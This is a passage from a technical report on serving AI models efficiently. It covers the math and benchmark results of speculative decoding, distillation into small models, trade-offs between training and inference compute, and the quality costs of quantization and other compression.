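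5. If it accepts all g tokens, it draws one more from the main model's last distribution.

A pass therefore yields at least one token and at most g + 1.

### Why the output stays the same

Suppose the text so far is "The meeting starts at" and only three continuations are possible.

| Next token | Main model, p | Drafter, d | Drafted and accepted | Drawn as a replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
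| nine | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| ten | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| noon | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The drafter proposes "nine" too often, so the system accepts it only 0.5/0.7 of the time. When the system rejects "nine", it substitutes one of the two tokens that the drafter proposes too rarely, so each token's total probability matches the main model's exactly.

This works for any two distributions. The system drafts and accepts token x with probability d(x) × min(1, p(x)/d(x)), which equals min(d(x), p(x)). The chance of a rejection is the sum of max(0, p − d) over all tokens. The replacement probabilities are divided by the same sum, so it cancels, and the system picks token x as a replacement with probability max(0, p(x) − d(x)). Adding the two probabilities for x gives p(x). The same argument applies to each later position, because the system reaches it only after accepting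 everything before it.

A poor drafter can slow the system down but cannot change the distribution of its output. Speculative decoding therefore does not change q, the share of usable work. In practice, individual answers can differ because chips round slightly differently when they process tokens in different groupings. *Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports such differences both with and without drafting. Changing the batch size alone moved the average answer length between 674 and 737 tokens.

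### Tokens per pass

Let a be the probability that the system accepts a drafted token, and assume it is the same at every position. In the example, a is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8, the overlap between the two distributions. The first draft survives with probability a, the second with probability a², and so on, and every pass adds one token from the main model. The expected number of tokens per pass is

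1 + a + a² + … + a^g = (1 − a^(g+1)) / (1 − a)

If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability 0.8, a four-token draft yields an average of about 3.4 tokens per pass of the large model. Doubling the draft to eight tokens raises the average only to 4.3, and no draft length can raise it above 5 at that acceptance rate.

Drafting also takes time. If one drafter pass takes a fraction c of the time of a main-model pass, then

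speedup = (1 − a^(g+1)) / ((1 − a) × (1 + gc))

Chen and colleagues tested the method on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters that took 14.1 milliseconds per token. Their 4-billion-parameter drafter took 1.8 milliseconds, so c was about 0.13. With a = 0.8 and four drafted tokens, the formula predicts a speedup of 2.2. Chen and colleagues measured speedups of 1.9 to 2.0 on news summaries and 2.5 on code, for one request at a time.

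A slow drafter can cancel out the speedup from accurate guesses. In tests by Liu and colleagues on school mathematics, Qwen3-8B accepted 81% of the tokens drafted by a smaller Qwen model, while Llama-3-70B accepted 75% from a smaller Llama. Llama still sped up much more, because its drafter took about 12.5% of the main model's time per pass, compared with about 37.5% for Qwen's.

### Where drafts come from

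A separate small model also needs its own KV cache. Adding the drafter to Qwen3-8B raised the cache from 144 to 256 kilobytes per token, so fewer long contexts fit in memory. EAGLE, a widely used alternative, adds one trained layer that takes the main model's internal results as input, and increases the cache by only about 3%.

The n-gram method needs no drafting model. It searches the earlier text for a match to the last few tokens and proposes the tokens that followed that match. This works poorly for most writing but well for code editing, where the output repeats much of the input.

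Many recent models include a drafter called a multi-token prediction head, a small extra layer that takes the main model's internal state and the token just chosen and predicts the next one. DeepSeek trained V3's head together with the rest of the model. To draft several tokens, the server runs the head repeatedly on its own guesses, so errors build up. In GLM-4.5-Air, an open Chinese model, acceptance fell from 92% for the first drafted token to 68% for the second and 38% for the third. In *AngelSpec*, a report from the Chinese company Tencent, Liu, Cen and colleagues (2026) describe a similar decline in Tencent's Hy3 model. They attribute it to training the head only on correct text and never on its own mistakes, and they retrained it on its own guesses.

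Parallel drafters produce all the guesses in one pass, so they can use more layers without a longer delay. But they choose each token without knowing the others, so if a reply could begin with "of course" or "no problem", the draft may read "of problem". In *DSpark*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe DeepSeek's solution, a small added component that adjusts each guess to the token before it. On three Qwen3 models, it yielded 27% to 31% more tokens per pass than the latest EAGLE version they tested. Tokens per pass varied even more with the subject of the text. With the smallest model, DSpark averaged 5.6 on mathematics, 5.1 on code and 3.5 on everyday chat.

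Developers can add such a drafter to a finished model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes training DSpark after the main training run, with the main model's weights frozen. Developers with a fixed stock of chips could therefore still use speculative decoding even if they stopped training large models.

### Faster replies and more tokens per chip

The speedup formula assumes that checking g + 1 tokens takes no longer than producing one, which is true only while the chip has spare arithmetic capacity. With a = 0.8 and g = 4, the main model processes five tokens for every 3.4 it outputs, so arithmetic per output token rises by about half. A chip whose arithmetic units were already fully busy with decoding would produce a third fewer tokens with speculation.

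The earlier timing model of a GB200 rack, with efficiencies fitted to real tests, shows when the gain from speculative decoding disappears. The figures below are for Kimi K2.6 with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, and they exclude the drafter's work.

| Minimum speed for each user | Output of the rack without speculation | With speculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 tokens per second | 410,000 per second | 430,000 per second | 1.03× |
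| 50 tokens per second | 360,000 per second | 420,000 per second | 1.15× |
| 100 tokens per second | 130,000 per second | 380,000 per second | 3× |

At 35 tokens a second, the operator can fill the rack with nearly 12,000 requests, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. At 100 tokens a second, the rack can serve only about 1,300 requests without speculation, and most of its arithmetic units are idle. Speculation triples τ at that speed, and so triples the number of fast AI workers, but it hardly changes the maximum number of slow ones.

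Epoch AI estimates that speculative decoding gives an overall gain of 1.6 to 2 times. This estimate combines a tripling of decode throughput at a fixed batch size with no gain in prefill. It fits a server that runs the two stages in turn and spends 56% to 75% of its time on decode. It is too high for a full rack that overlaps the stages, where prefill already uses most of the arithmetic capacity.

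In small batches, speculative decoding makes the chips read more of a mixture-of-experts model's weights. Checking five tokens for a single user of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would require reading about 29 experts per layer instead of six, by the formula for experts read, if each token were routed independently. The extra reading takes time even when the chips have spare capacity for arithmetic. It disappears in large batches, because the chips read nearly all the experts anyway.

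### Tests on busy servers

Most early tests ran one request at a time. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested speculative decoding in vLLM, a widely used serving program, on H100 chips. For Llama-3.1-8B with EAGLE on school mathematics, the speedup fell from 1.73x with one request to 1.21x with 128 at once. Checking the drafts took up to 95% of the running time, so rejected drafts wasted more time as the server filled up.

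Drafting a wide tree of alternative continuations instead of a single chain makes this worse. With one request, a tree of 21 candidates made Qwen3-8B 1.85 times as fast as plain decoding, compared with 1.65 for a chain of three. At 64 requests, the tree was slower than plain decoding in every test, because the system rejected about nine in ten candidates. Small trees do better. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (Liu and Li, 2026) compared trees and chains with the same limit on tokens to check, between five and eight. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, trees gave up to 18.5% more throughput than chains for batches of 1 to 64, with the largest gains in small and medium batches.

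DeepSeek's servers first drafted one token at a time for V4, because always drafting three or five lowered total throughput under heavy load. DSpark drafts five tokens and varies how many of them the main model checks. A small component estimates each drafted token's chance of being accepted, and the scheduler ranks the tokens from all requests by that estimate. It sends the highest-ranked ones to the main model, up to the number that gives the highest expected throughput. To keep the output exact, the decision to check a token must not depend on that token or on later ones. DeepSeek meets this condition by using estimates made two steps earlier to set how many tokens are checked.

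On live traffic, DSpark raised V4-Flash's total throughput by 51% when each user received at least 80 tokens a second, and V4-Pro's by 52% at 35 tokens a second. The baseline was the older one-token drafting, so the gain over plain decoding was probably larger. V4-Flash's nominal gain was 661% at 120 tokens a second, but the old system could barely serve anyone at that speed, and Cheng and colleagues do not treat the figure as representative.

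The live results also show why speculation can help a large operator. DeepSeek's serving engines typically handled fewer than 200 requests at once for V4-Flash and 150 for V4-Pro, because cache memory and traffic limited the batch. If the batch cannot grow, a chip can produce more tokens only by generating each reply faster, so any increase in speed raises τ by the same factor.

Under heavier loads, drafting can take up a larger share of the time. The Meta paper *ForeSpark* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of DSpark that drafted 15 tokens per request. With 512 requests, the main model checked fewer than four of the 15 tokens drafted for each request, and drafting took up to 40% of the time. The paper's own method, also called ForeSpark, predicts how many tokens are worth drafting before it drafts any. At equal speed per user, its throughput was up to 1.77 times DSpark's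 and 2.49 times that of plain decoding. Plain decoding still produced the most tokens in one case, Qwen3-14B at the heaviest load with prefill excluded. When the same model served conversations with long histories, ForeSpark stayed ahead at the heaviest load, which Song and colleagues attribute to cache reads that kept the chips limited by memory bandwidth.

Tencent's parallel drafter achieved speedups in the same range, making the company's Hy3 model 1.98 to 2.4 times as fast as plain decoding with 4 to 64 simultaneous requests. The tests did not include hundreds of simultaneous requests, the load at which ForeSpark's advantage over plain decoding narrowed.

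The least favorable results come from agents. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran a programming agent on Qwen3-8B. EAGLE-3 made it more than 2.5 times as fast with one request, but above 32 requests the existing methods they tested were slower than plain decoding. The main model rejected 53% of EAGLE-3's drafts and 89% of those from n-gram lookup. AgentSpec copies only from earlier text of the same kind, such as previous reasoning or previous tool calls for the same task. This cut rejections to 26%, and the method stayed faster than plain decoding, with a maximum speedup of 2.02 times. It requires the agent software to label each kind of text. An 8-billion-parameter dense model is also a hard case, because its arithmetic units reach capacity at much smaller batches than those of a large mixture-of-experts model.

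### Room for improvement

Better use of existing drafters can still speed up decoding. Zeng and Zanette (2026), in *Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think*, point out that the random numbers used for acceptance can be drawn before drafting starts. Suppose the drafter gives a token a probability of 0.5. If the random draw is 0.1, the system will accept the token as long as the main model gives it at least 0.05. If the draw is 0.9, the main model must give it at least 0.45, so the drafter should prepare alternatives. Using the draws this way made decoding up to 24.6% faster than strong existing methods, with no new training and no change to the output distribution. With built-in prediction heads, the speedup over plain decoding rose from 2.0–2.2 times to 2.1–2.4 times. These figures are for one request at a time on H200 chips, but the method also sped up decoding with several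 requests at once.

Liu, Yu and colleagues estimated an upper limit on the speedup from two current drafters by simulating perfect predictions of which one would do better and how many of its tokens the main model would accept. In the simulation, Llama-3.1-8B ran at most 4.9 times as fast as with plain decoding. A real scheduler's predictions are imperfect, and its speedup also depends on how full the chip is. Where memory limits the batch size, smaller KV caches reduce the speedup, because the chip can hold more requests and so has less idle computing capacity for checking drafts.

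## Distilled small models

In distillation, developers train a small model, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher, and then deploy only the student. Speculative decoding, by contrast, still needs the large model to check every token. A student with a quarter of the teacher's active parameters needs roughly a quarter of the arithmetic per token, so it can raise τ nearly fourfold even on a rack whose arithmetic units are already busy, where speculation hardly helps. The gain in N then depends on how far q falls.

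### Three ways to train a student

In ordinary training, the target at each position is the token that actually comes next in the text. A student can instead learn to match all of the teacher's probabilities. If p(x) is the probability the teacher gives to token x and s(x) is the student's, the loss at each position is

loss = −Σ p(x) × ln s(x)

with the sum taken over every token in the vocabulary. In the earlier example, "The meeting starts at", a teacher with the main model's probabilities would give "nine" 0.5, "ten" 0.3 and "noon" 0.2. If the original text continued with "nine", ordinary training would teach the student only that "nine" was right. Distillation also teaches it that "ten" and "noon" were reasonable. A student with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has a loss of 1.08, and a student that matches the teacher exactly reaches the minimum, 1.03.

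Developers can also train the student on answers the teacher wrote, often with the reasoning included, as if they were ordinary text, and can throw out wrong answers first. This works even when the teacher's owner sells access to its output but keeps its probabilities private. However, the student trains only on the teacher's text, so it never learns to recover from its own mistakes. Tencent found the same problem in its built-in drafter.

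On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write the text. The teacher then computes its own probabilities at every position, which amounts to grading each token. *DeepSeek-V4* describes how DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, using worked examples and then reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. The final model learned from all the specialists by minimizing

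Σ s(x) × ln(s(x) / p(x))

This loss mainly penalizes the student for giving high probability to tokens that the teacher gives low probability. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.01, that token adds about 0.6 to the loss. If the probabilities are swapped, the token's own contribution is close to zero. A small student can therefore give little probability to some of the teacher's likely tokens and still have a low loss.

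DeepSeek distilled V4.1-Flash from more than 40 teacher models, some with different architectures from the student's. This kind of distillation combines the skills of several models in one, and the teachers don't have to be larger than the student.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

The most thorough comparison comes from Apple. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, using the probability-matching loss. The results fit a law of the form

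student's loss = teacher's loss + M × (A/n^a + B/d^b)^c

where n is the student's number of parameters, d is the number of tokens it trains on, and A, B, a, b and c are fitted constants. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's own loss. M measures how hard the teacher is to imitate, and it grows as the teacher improves. A better teacher therefore lowers the first term but raises the second, and past a certain point it produces a worse student.

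Distillation also takes more compute per training token. Training takes about six operations per student parameter, and getting the teacher's probabilities takes about two per teacher parameter. A teacher three times the student's size therefore doubles the compute, unless developers store the probabilities and reuse them.

Busbridge and colleagues conclude that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only if two conditions hold. First, the teacher must already exist or have other uses. A developer who has to train a teacher for only one student would get a better model by using the whole budget for ordinary training. Second, the student's training budget must be below a threshold, which rises with the student's size. With enough data and compute, ordinary training catches up with distillation and can overtake it. When all of the teacher's compute was counted, the best teacher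 was only slightly larger than the student, because larger teachers took too much compute to run.

A company that already sells access to a large model meets the first condition, so distillation is more attractive to leading laboratories than to newcomers. The second condition is harder to judge, because the experiments measured only how well models predicted English web text and did not cover training on written reasoning or on-policy distillation. Practical results are mostly favorable. Busbridge and colleagues list several model families that improved when developers used distillation in the main training run, along with one study that found the opposite. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) notes that developers increasingly use distillation to train the strongest small models.

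### Spending more on training to save on inference

Distillation is one of several ways to reduce inference compute by using more compute in training. Another is overtraining, which means training a small model on far more text than the roughly 20 tokens per parameter that make the best use of training compute. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson surveyed these methods in 2023. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* summarizes their rule of thumb that each method can cut inference compute by about one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) in exchange for somewhat more than one order of magnitude of extra training compute. Overtraining is relatively inefficient. At most, it cuts inference compute by a factor of 5 for 16 times the training compute, which is 1.7 orders of magnitude of extra training compute for each order of magnitude saved in inference.

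Conversely, a less trained model can make up for some of its weakness by reasoning longer. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares models on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. To score 70%, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens, about 14 times the 111,300 needed by the more trained models. If the less trained models were also about a third of the size, as is typical for that difference in training, they did only about 4.5 times as much arithmetic to reach that score.

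Epoch AI also derives the best way to divide computing power between training and inference. If multiplying training compute by 10^b cuts the compute needed for inference by a factor of 10^a, training should get a/(a + b) of the total. That share is half if a tenfold increase in training compute cuts inference compute tenfold, and a third if the same cut takes a hundredfold increase. In the first case, a company that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference could serve the same users with 10 units for each.

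With a fixed stock of chips, the extra training uses chips that would otherwise serve users. The table shows how total output changes once a company has moved some of those chips to training, kept them there, and put the better-trained model into use.

| Share of chips used for training | Chips left for inference | Output if 10× training makes inference 10× cheaper | Output if 100× training makes inference 10× cheaper |
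|---|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | From 99% to 90% | 9.1× | 2.9× |
| From 10% to 50% | From 90% to 50% | 2.8× | 1.2× |
| From 50% to 75% | From 50% to 25% | 0.75× | 0.61× |

OpenAI already used about half of its computing for research and development in 2025, so by this estimate it would lose output by moving more chips out of deployment. It could still move some chips from experiments to final training runs. A developer could also train each model for longer on the same chips, but each tenfold increase in training compute would take ten times as long.

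For small models, text is likely to run out before chips do. By the earlier estimate, a training run 16 times as long as V4.1-Flash's would occupy a million H100s for less than a day and a half, but it would need 720 trillion tokens instead of 45 trillion. Distillation is useful here because it worked better in the Apple experiments when training tokens were limited. A teacher model can also write new text, though the quality of that text matters. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that DeepSeek removed model-written text that added little information, including the output of weaker models, because it might do harm over a long training run.

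The savings are also limited. Epoch AI estimates that even a combination of methods usually covers only a few orders of magnitude. Overtraining and distillation both work by making the model smaller, so a developer who uses both can't count on multiplying the savings from each.

### Cheap models against flagships

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its GPT-5.6 family, in July 2026, eleven weeks after its flagship GPT-5.5. Luna costs $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, a fifth of GPT-5.5's prices. Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, compared the two on 23 benchmarks and found that Luna won 9 and lost 14. It did best on agent and professional tasks, where it won 7 of 10. These are some of the scores from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026):

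| Benchmark | Luna | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam (long professional tasks) | 50.3% | 46.9% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 62.7% | 59.4% |
| HealthBench Professional (medicine) | 55.7% | 49.5% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 45.6% | 47.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 92.3% | 93.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 58.5% | 72.5% |
| MRCR (recall from 256,000 to 512,000 tokens) | 41.3% | 81.5% |

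Most of the gaps are small, but Luna's recall from long texts is only half as good. This could matter a lot for an agent that must remember an instruction from hours earlier. However, Luna beat GPT-5.5 on GraphWalks, which tests reasoning over long texts.

OpenAI did not say whether Luna was distilled from another model, so Luna alone does not show what distillation can do. A model's low price may also come from a better architecture, better data, more efficient serving software or a smaller profit margin. The same uncertainty applies to later models such as GPT-6 Luna, which costs $0.10 per million input tokens, a hundredth of the $10 that OpenAI charges for its flagship, GPT-6 Astra. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Rolls Out Cheaper GPT-6 Sol & Luna Models* that OpenAI said only that its cheaper GPT-6 models used similar training methods.

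DeepSeek compared the base models of V4.1-Flash and the larger V4-Pro, which had been through the main training run but had not yet been trained to act as assistants and agents. It reports that V4.1-Flash activates a quarter as many parameters per token as V4-Pro.

| Benchmark | V4.1-Flash-Base | V4-Pro-Base |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 74.1 | 73.5 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 79.4 | 76.8 |
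| MATH (competition mathematics) | 61.1 | 64.5 |
| LongBench-V2 (long texts) | 45.2 | 51.5 |
| SimpleQA Verified (recall of facts) | 42.3 | 55.2 |

DeepSeek describes the two models as fully on par, which is generous because V4.1-Flash scored lower on 12 of the 16 benchmarks used to test both. Most of those gaps were small, and the largest was in recalling facts, which a smaller model has less room to store. V4.1-Flash was better at predicting the text of DeepSeek's unpublished documents and code. DeepSeek credits improvements in its training data, and the distillation from 40 teachers cannot explain the result because it came after this comparison.

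### Small models as the bulk of AI labor

Supporters of small models argue that most of an agent's work is routine. An agent that fixes a program spends many of its steps opening files, running tests and searching text, and few on difficult decisions. Developers already sell cheaper models for such routine work. Neowin's *OpenAI introduces GPT‑5.4 mini and nano* reports that OpenAI recommends its smallest GPT-5.4 model for sorting and extracting data and for helping larger coding agents. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the cheaper Sol as the company's "go-to model for everyday work" and Astra as the model for the hardest projects.

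DeepSeek goes further and estimates that V4.1-Flash can complete over 95% of real-world tasks. It doesn't explain how it reached this figure, so its benchmark results are better evidence. After full training, V4.1-Flash solved 74.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software engineering test, compared with 74.0% for Anthropic's Opus 5 and 73.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of Luna's family. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which includes scientific work that needs expert knowledge, V4.1-Flash solved 31.2%, compared with 51.8% for Opus 5.

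A small model can add many workers even if it fails fairly often. Suppose an operator gives every task to a small model first and passes its failures to a large one. If the small model uses a share c of the large model's chip time per task and fails on a share f, the average cost per task, compared with using the large model for everything, is

c + f

With c at 0.25 and f at 0.05, compute per task falls to 0.30 times its original level, so the same chips can do 3.3 times as much work. With f at 0.3, they can do 1.8 times as much. If the small model also needs twice as many tokens per task, c rises to 0.5 and the gain falls to 1.25 times. The calculation assumes that every failure is noticed without extra work, which is realistic for code with good tests but not for legal advice.

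Kaliaperumal's results suggest that the savings on difficult work are modest. On 14 benchmarks, choosing the cheapest model within one point of the best cut the cost by 5%, compared with always choosing the best of six models. When GPT-5.6 Sol won, cheaper models usually trailed it by more than a point. But developers design benchmarks to be hard for the best models, so cheap models can probably take over a larger share of ordinary office work. Benchmark scores can also overstate how useful a model is. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers of GPT-6.2 complained that it got stuck in unproductive loops and ended tasks too soon, despite its strong scores.

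### Dependence on a teacher

If small models get their abilities from large ones, their progress may stop when the large ones stop improving. In the Apple law, a student with unlimited parameters and data only reaches its teacher's loss. Developers could keep making smaller copies of the last flagship, but the gain would be limited. If models at a fifth of the cost took over all of the flagship's work, N would rise fivefold, then stay there unless developers found another source of improvement.

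This problem is less serious for work that is easy to check, because students can learn it without a stronger model. A developer can have an existing model attempt a problem many times, keep the answers that pass a test and train a student on those. In Villalobos and Atkinson's survey, repeated attempts could replace up to a thousandfold increase in training compute when answers were easy to check, but this took up to a million times as much inference. When answers were hard to check, repeated attempts could replace only a tenfold increase. Code and mathematics are often easy to check, so small models could keep improving in those fields after the frontier stalled. Improvement would be harder in management or medicine, where the result of a decision may take months to appear. Generating the attempts would also take chips away from deployment.

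Small models could also improve through ordinary training, since the Apple results suggest that a teacher mainly saves data and compute. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that low-budget models will approach the best ones because returns to training compute diminish. They compare a developer with a constant budget to one that starts with the same budget but increases its spending 3.6-fold a year. Under their formula, the gap in loss peaks after about three years and then shrinks. If hardware and spending stopped growing but better algorithms continued to multiply the value of each unit of compute by 2.8 a year, the gap would shrink by about 15% a year under the same formula. Developers might never find some of those algorithms without larger experiments to test them on.

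The argument is weaker for agents than for single answers. Gundlach and colleagues find that the large model keeps its advantage for longer when a task requires several correct steps in a row. They are also unsure whether convergence would hold for models trained by reinforcement learning or on their own output, because such models can acquire skills absent from human text. Most recent progress in agents has come from such training. As long as it keeps improving flagship models, small models will have better teachers but a larger gap to close.

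## What compression costs in quality

Quantization, distillation and pruning (removing some of a trained model's parameters) all raise τ, the number of tokens a chip produces. They raise the number of AI workers by the same factor only if q, the share of usable work, and w, the tokens needed per unit of work, stay the same. Average benchmark scores predict q and w poorly.

### How average scores hide changes

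Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. After compression, it gets 50 of those wrong but 45 of the other 200 right. Its score falls only from 80% to 79.5%, although 95 answers have changed between right and wrong. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) called such changes flips and found many even in compressed models that were as accurate as the original. The compressed models also did significantly worse on MT-Bench, a test of free-form conversation.

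Flips, where compression changes the model's top token, mostly happen when the top two tokens were already nearly tied. Rounding the weights shifts every candidate token's probability slightly. This can reverse the order of two tokens with probabilities of 0.41 and 0.39, but not of two with 0.95 and 0.02. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models with the originals on the same text. The share of positions where the top token changed was close to one minus the overlap between the two models' probabilities, the same overlap that sets the acceptance rate in speculative decoding. With 2-bit weights, 94% to 100% of the top tokens changed.

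A compressed agent can also reach the same score but do more work to get there. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) tested four coding models on programming-contest problems at 16 and 4 bits and found no statistically significant loss of accuracy. At 16 bits, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, succeeded 17 times without running its code and 10 times after at least one test run. With one 4-bit method, it succeeded 25 times, always after at least one test run. The 32-billion-parameter version's accuracy fell from 13.9% to 10.7%, but the test was too small to tell whether that loss was real.

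### Where the losses begin

*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 into smaller Qwen models. The table gives their average scores on five tests of mathematics, science and programming, using the best quantization method for each format.

| Format | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
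| 16 bits | 48.7 | 63.3 | 71.9 | 74.5 |
| 8-bit weights, activations and cache | 49.7 | 64.2 | 72.9 | 75.1 |
| 4-bit weights only | 47.4 | 63.9 | 70.3 | 73.7 |
| 4-bit cache only | 47.4 | 61.6 | 71.8 | 74.5 |
| 3-bit weights only | 38.1 | 58.8 | 69.1 | 71.3 |
| 4-bit weights, activations and cache | 38.4 | 52.9 | 67.4 | 72.2 |

Picking the best method after the test slightly inflates the compressed models' scores, which may be why the 8-bit models score higher than the originals. Using 8-bit numbers causes no measurable loss, and 4-bit weights lower scores by at most 1.6 points. Clear losses begin with 3-bit weights or 4-bit activations, and they are much larger in small models.

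The rounding method can matter as much as the number of bits. When Liu and colleagues rounded the 32-billion-parameter model to MXFP4 throughout, its average score fell to 62.3, ten points lower than with the best 4-bit method. Most of the losses in this section come from models rounded after training, so they probably overstate the damage to models trained to work with 4-bit weights, such as Kimi K2 Thinking.

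Compression reduces accuracy more on harder tasks. With 4-bit numbers throughout, the 32-billion-parameter model lost 4.2 points on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, 1.4 points on an easier test, and none on school mathematics. With 3-bit weights, QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, lost about 15 points on AIME, while the distilled model of the same size lost 10.

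Long inputs make 4-bit weights riskier too. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) tested five Llama and Qwen models on retrieval from long texts, reasoning about whole novels, and writing. Two 8-bit methods lowered scores by less than one point on average. Three 4-bit methods lowered them by 1.8, 2.7 and 6.9 points, and the losses in retrieval grew with the length of the input. The worst of the three, which is the default in some popular software, lowered Llama-3.1 70B's score on one retrieval test by 59 points, yet Qwen-2.5 72B scored slightly higher with it than without it. An operator therefore can't predict the loss from the format alone.

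The same 4-bit methods reduced quality more in languages other than English. The worst one lowered scores by 14 points in widely used languages, while none lowered English scores by more than 4.6 points. *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024) reports much smaller losses of 0.7% in Latin-script languages and 1.9% in others for a 103-billion-parameter model. Part of this loss is avoidable. The sample text that guides the rounding is usually in English, and *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) reports that samples in several languages can give better results.

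### Facts and reasoning

Researchers disagree about which knowledge compression removes first. Wang and Bagci damaged eight models in seven ways, including pruning and quantization, in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order* (2026). Among facts that the intact model knew, those with rare answers disappeared first. *ACE-Compression* (2026) likewise reports that specialized knowledge about particular characters and people degrades more than broad academic knowledge, modestly under quantization and more under pruning.

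*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite under stronger compression, which removed a larger share of the correct answers about well-known subjects than about obscure ones. Mild compression preserved both at similar rates. Wu and colleagues sorted facts by the popularity of the subject in the question, while Wang and Bagci sorted them by how often the answer appeared in a large collection of text. When Wang and Bagci separated the frequency of the answer from that of the subject for capital cities, common capitals survived longer regardless of how often the text mentioned their countries, and the country's frequency made little difference. So the evidence that compression removes rare knowledge first is stronger for rare answers than for obscure subjects.

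The form of the answer matters even more. In Wang and Bagci's tests of compressed models, the ability to write an answer in JSON, a structured data format, declined about twice as fast as the ability to pick it from a list. This may partly explain why, in *UniComp* (2026), a pruned Llama-3.1-8B kept 84% of its score on multiple-choice knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning. A distilled version kept 92% and 47%. Quantized versions kept over 97% on knowledge. Reasoning also has more steps at which an error can occur, and *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (2025) argues that reasoning is sensitive to low precision because errors build up across those steps.

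Distillation into a smaller model also loses factual knowledge. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), scores on a test of factual knowledge rise by about 16 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predict the score better than active parameters do. Making a model sparser therefore reduces arithmetic without losing knowledge the way making it smaller does.

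### Agents

Some compressed agents keep their score because the benchmark allows mistakes. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested customer-service agents that can make up to ten failed tool calls before the test ends the conversation. The table shows results for Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model, in 456 conversations about telephone problems. With the repair prompt, the agent receives the list of its tools after each failed call and tries again.

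| | 16 bits | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights with repair prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 66.7% | 65.4% | 71.3% |
| Calls to tools the agent does not have | 19.5% | 38.3% | 2.9% |
| Failed calls per conversation | 1.45 | 3.64 | 0.21 |
| All tool calls per conversation | 7.3 | 9.4 | 6.2 |
| Conversations that reached the error limit | 5 | 46 | 0 |

Quantization to 4 bits led the agent to make the same kinds of mistakes as the 16-bit version, but more often. Only 3 of the 4-bit agent's 1,646 bad calls were to tools that the 16-bit agent had never wrongly called. If the test had allowed only two failed calls, the gap between the two agents in completed tasks would have been 16.7 points instead of 1.3. A company whose agent issues refunds or deletes files may need a limit below two.

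Gemma was the extreme case. Jang and colleagues found a significant rise in bad calls in only two of ten combinations of model and task. Qwen-3.6-27B's rate of bad calls went from 0.38% at 16 bits to 0.47% at 4 bits. With 8-bit weights, no combination got significantly worse.

Older and smaller agents lost more quality. *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that 4-bit quantization lowered performance by 1% to 3% on planning workflows and using tools, but by 10% to 15% on simulated real-world tasks such as games and science experiments. Distilled reasoning models did even worse. On a tool-use test, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 70%, while the version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 43.6%. On a planning test, progress fell from 33% to 1%. The paper points out that DeepSeek-R1 had little training as an agent. DeepSeek's later V4.1-Flash is also distilled and works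 well as an agent, so distillation doesn't always produce weak agents. But small distilled models may still be less reliable than their scores suggest. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks.

### Longer answers

Compression can also raise w by making models reason at greater length. Liu and colleagues found that 3-bit weights lengthened the models' reasoning but 4-bit weights did not. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) found that newer Qwen3 models wrote more reasoning tokens even at 4 bits, 4% to 14% more with good compression methods and about 43% more with plain rounding. At 3 bits, the increase ranged from 19% to 292%. In one test, a small model took 292 seconds at 4 bits and 285 seconds at 16 bits, even though the 4-bit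 version could generate tokens up to 1.4 times as fast.

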